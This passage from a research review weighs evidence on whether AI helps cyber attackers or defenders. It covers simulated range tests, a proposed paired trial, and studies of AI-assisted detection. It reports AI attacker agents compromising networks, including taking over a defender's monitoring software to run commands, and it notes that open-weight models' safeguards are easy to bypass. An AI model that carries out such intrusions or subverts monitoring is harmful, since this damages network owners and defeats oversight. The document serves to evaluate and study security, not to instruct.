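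Each defended result comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the difference. In the other undefended session, the attacker also took over only six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. The researchers work with Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller model, but they report its failures in detail.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more tests, in which Opus 4.6 imitated five state-backed hacking groups. The paper counts all ten attacks on the company network as attacker successes, and all ten on a military network as defended or stalemates. Three attackers were never detected, and detecting the others took between 8 minutes and more than two hours. Most detections came from obvious signs such as scans and repeated failed logins. In eight of the ten company tests, the attacker took control of the defender's monitoring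 software and used it to run commands on other machines.

On the company network, attackers took over 4.6 machines on average when Opus defended and 9.8 when the smaller model did. Balassone and colleagues use a yes-or-no endpoint that hides this difference, so their conclusion that the network's layout alone determined who won goes too far. Another problem with the scoring is that taking over two machines counts as a win for the attacker in one company test but for the defender in a military test.

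The military network was hard to attack even without a defender. An earlier AI attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take it over, and gained only three machines in its first four-hour session. Ten failures in sessions of about six hours are therefore weak evidence of how much the defenders contributed.

These tests had no human attackers or defenders and used models from early 2026 or earlier. AISI plans its own ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

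### The paired design

A paired trial tests attackers with and without AI against defenders with and without AI. Researchers would randomly assign AI to half the attackers and half the blue teams, and each blue team would face both kinds of attacker in random order. The table shows invented compromise rates for the four combinations.

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI | Benefit to defenders |
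|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Attackers with AI | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Attacker uplift | 20 points | 10 points | |

A trial that gave AI only to attackers would find an uplift of 20 percentage points, from a 40% compromise rate to 60%. If the defenders had AI in both arms, the uplift would be 10 points, from 25% to 35%. Giving AI to both sides would therefore lower the compromise rate from 40% to 35%, making the network safer even though AI still helps the attackers.

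AI makes attackers 1.5 times as likely to succeed against ordinary defenders (60% instead of 40%) and 1.4 times as likely against defenders with AI (35% instead of 25%), so its relative benefit is almost the same in both cases. The gain falls from 20 percentage points to 10 mostly because the defenders' AI makes attacks less likely to succeed, whether or not the attackers use AI.

Some of these comparisons need far more sessions than others. Assuming independent results, the trial would need the following numbers for an 80% chance of a significant result:

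| Comparison | True difference | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uplift, averaged over both kinds of defender | 15 points | about 310 across all four combinations |
| Attacker uplift against defenders without AI | 20 points | about 190 across two combinations |
| Change in attacker uplift when defenders get AI | 10 points | about 2,800 across all four combinations |
| Effect of giving AI to both sides | 5 points | about 2,900 across two combinations |

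These numbers can increase when several attackers face the same team, especially for the last comparison. A trial with human teams could therefore measure the average uplift reasonably well, but it probably couldn't show whether giving AI to both sides makes a network safer. AI defenders would make thousands of sessions affordable if human attackers took part in only some of them.

No trial that fills all four combinations with human attackers and defenders appears to have been published by early December 2026.

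### How much AI helps defenders

Human evidence on assisted defence is even scarcer than on attack. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested non-experts on two tasks. In the phishing task, 34 people each judged six emails, three alone and three with Llama 2. In the intrusion task, 24 people with a computing background judged four samples of network traffic, half of them with GPT-4.

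| Task | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Attacks correctly identified | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing | Alarms that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Intrusion | Attacks correctly identified | 59% | 75% |
| Intrusion | Alarms that were correct | 73% | 78% |

The researchers combined the two measures into an F1 score, which is high only if people find most attacks and raise few false alarms. The score rose from 0.81 to 0.84 for phishing and from 0.65 to 0.77 for intrusion.

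The larger gain, in the intrusion task, comes from a weaker design. Every participant worked first without AI and then with it, so practice could explain some of the improvement, as in Meta's trial. The reported unaided detection rate of 58.5% also doesn't fit the study's description. If 24 people each judged one attack without AI, the closest possible rates would be 58.3% and 62.5%. A rate of 58.5% matches 24 out of 41, but even with 41 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gain would run from about −7 to 39 points.

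The study is more useful for showing how AI changes people's decisions. Across the two tasks, participants corrected 28 wrong answers after the AI gave the right one, but abandoned 8 right answers after it gave a wrong one. In the phishing task, they were more likely to follow advice the model stated confidently. An attacker who could mislead the model might therefore mislead the people who rely on it.

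The UK government's 2026 tests involved working staff and real systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how government teams met weekly to scan their public code with frontier models. Their 407 findings cost £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. The teams have since fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

The models produced candidate flaws much faster than people could check them, and every real flaw still had to go through the usual process for fixing software. The tests had no control arm, so they don't show how many of the flaws the same staff would have found with ordinary tools. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* (Witts, 2026) reports a senior official's estimate that finding such vulnerabilities would previously have taken weeks or months. That baseline is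 plausible, but it wasn't measured.

Detecting an attack in progress may be harder for AI than finding flaws in code. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested models on searching raw Windows logs for signs of an intruder. Security Today (2026) reports that none of the 11 models passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each attack tactic. The models worked alone, and an analyst who knew the network might have done much better with their help than they did.

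### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

People who expect AI to favour attackers argue that an attacker needs only one way in and can ignore whatever breaks along the way, while defenders have to protect every system without interrupting its users. The competition results fit this argument, since the defenders' success rate fell by more than half when they had to keep services running.

The opposing argument is that defenders know their own networks, can read their own source code and can fix a flaw for everyone at once. They can use AI to look for weaknesses before releasing software, and AI developers may give them new models before attackers get access. The government's tests fit this view. Both arguments are reasonable, and which one applies to an organisation probably depends on how quickly it can act on what AI finds.

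Patching speed can matter more than anything a one-day trial measures. Suppose an organisation updates its machines at a steady rate over the 30 days after a patch. If attackers need 14 days to build an exploit, 53% of the machines are still vulnerable when attacks begin. If AI cuts that to one day, 97% are still vulnerable. To get back to 53%, the organisation would have to update everything in about two days. A trial on a range with a fixed set of flaws doesn't measure whether attackers can build exploits faster than defenders can patch.

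Access to AI is also uneven, whereas the paired example compares cases where everyone on a side has AI or nobody does. If 80% of attackers and 30% of defenders have it, and the two are matched at random, the average compromise rate is about 49%. That is 9 points higher than if nobody had AI, even though giving it to everyone would lower the rate by 5 points.

Attackers don't choose targets at random. If they could identify and avoid defenders who have AI, the compromise rate would rise to 56%. AI could therefore make well-defended organisations safer while drawing more attacks to hospitals, schools and small companies that can't afford it.

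Defenders with early access to the best models may have only a short head start, and it helps only the organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in their systems. AISI estimated in 2026 that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that open-weight models are also much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

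Lower costs can increase the number of attacks as well as their success rate. If 100 attacks succeed 40% of the time, there are 40 break-ins. If both sides get AI and the success rate falls to 35%, but attackers make twice as many attempts, there are 70 break-ins. AI also saves defenders time. After a breach, Hugging Face reported that AI had helped it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. But *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that there is no comparable human baseline and no common measure of the speed of attack and defence.

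A paired trial can supply the compromise rates for these calculations, but researchers would need separate data on the number of attacks, the targets attackers choose and the speed of patching. Changing any of these can reverse the overall effect of AI, even if the trial's four rates are exactly right.
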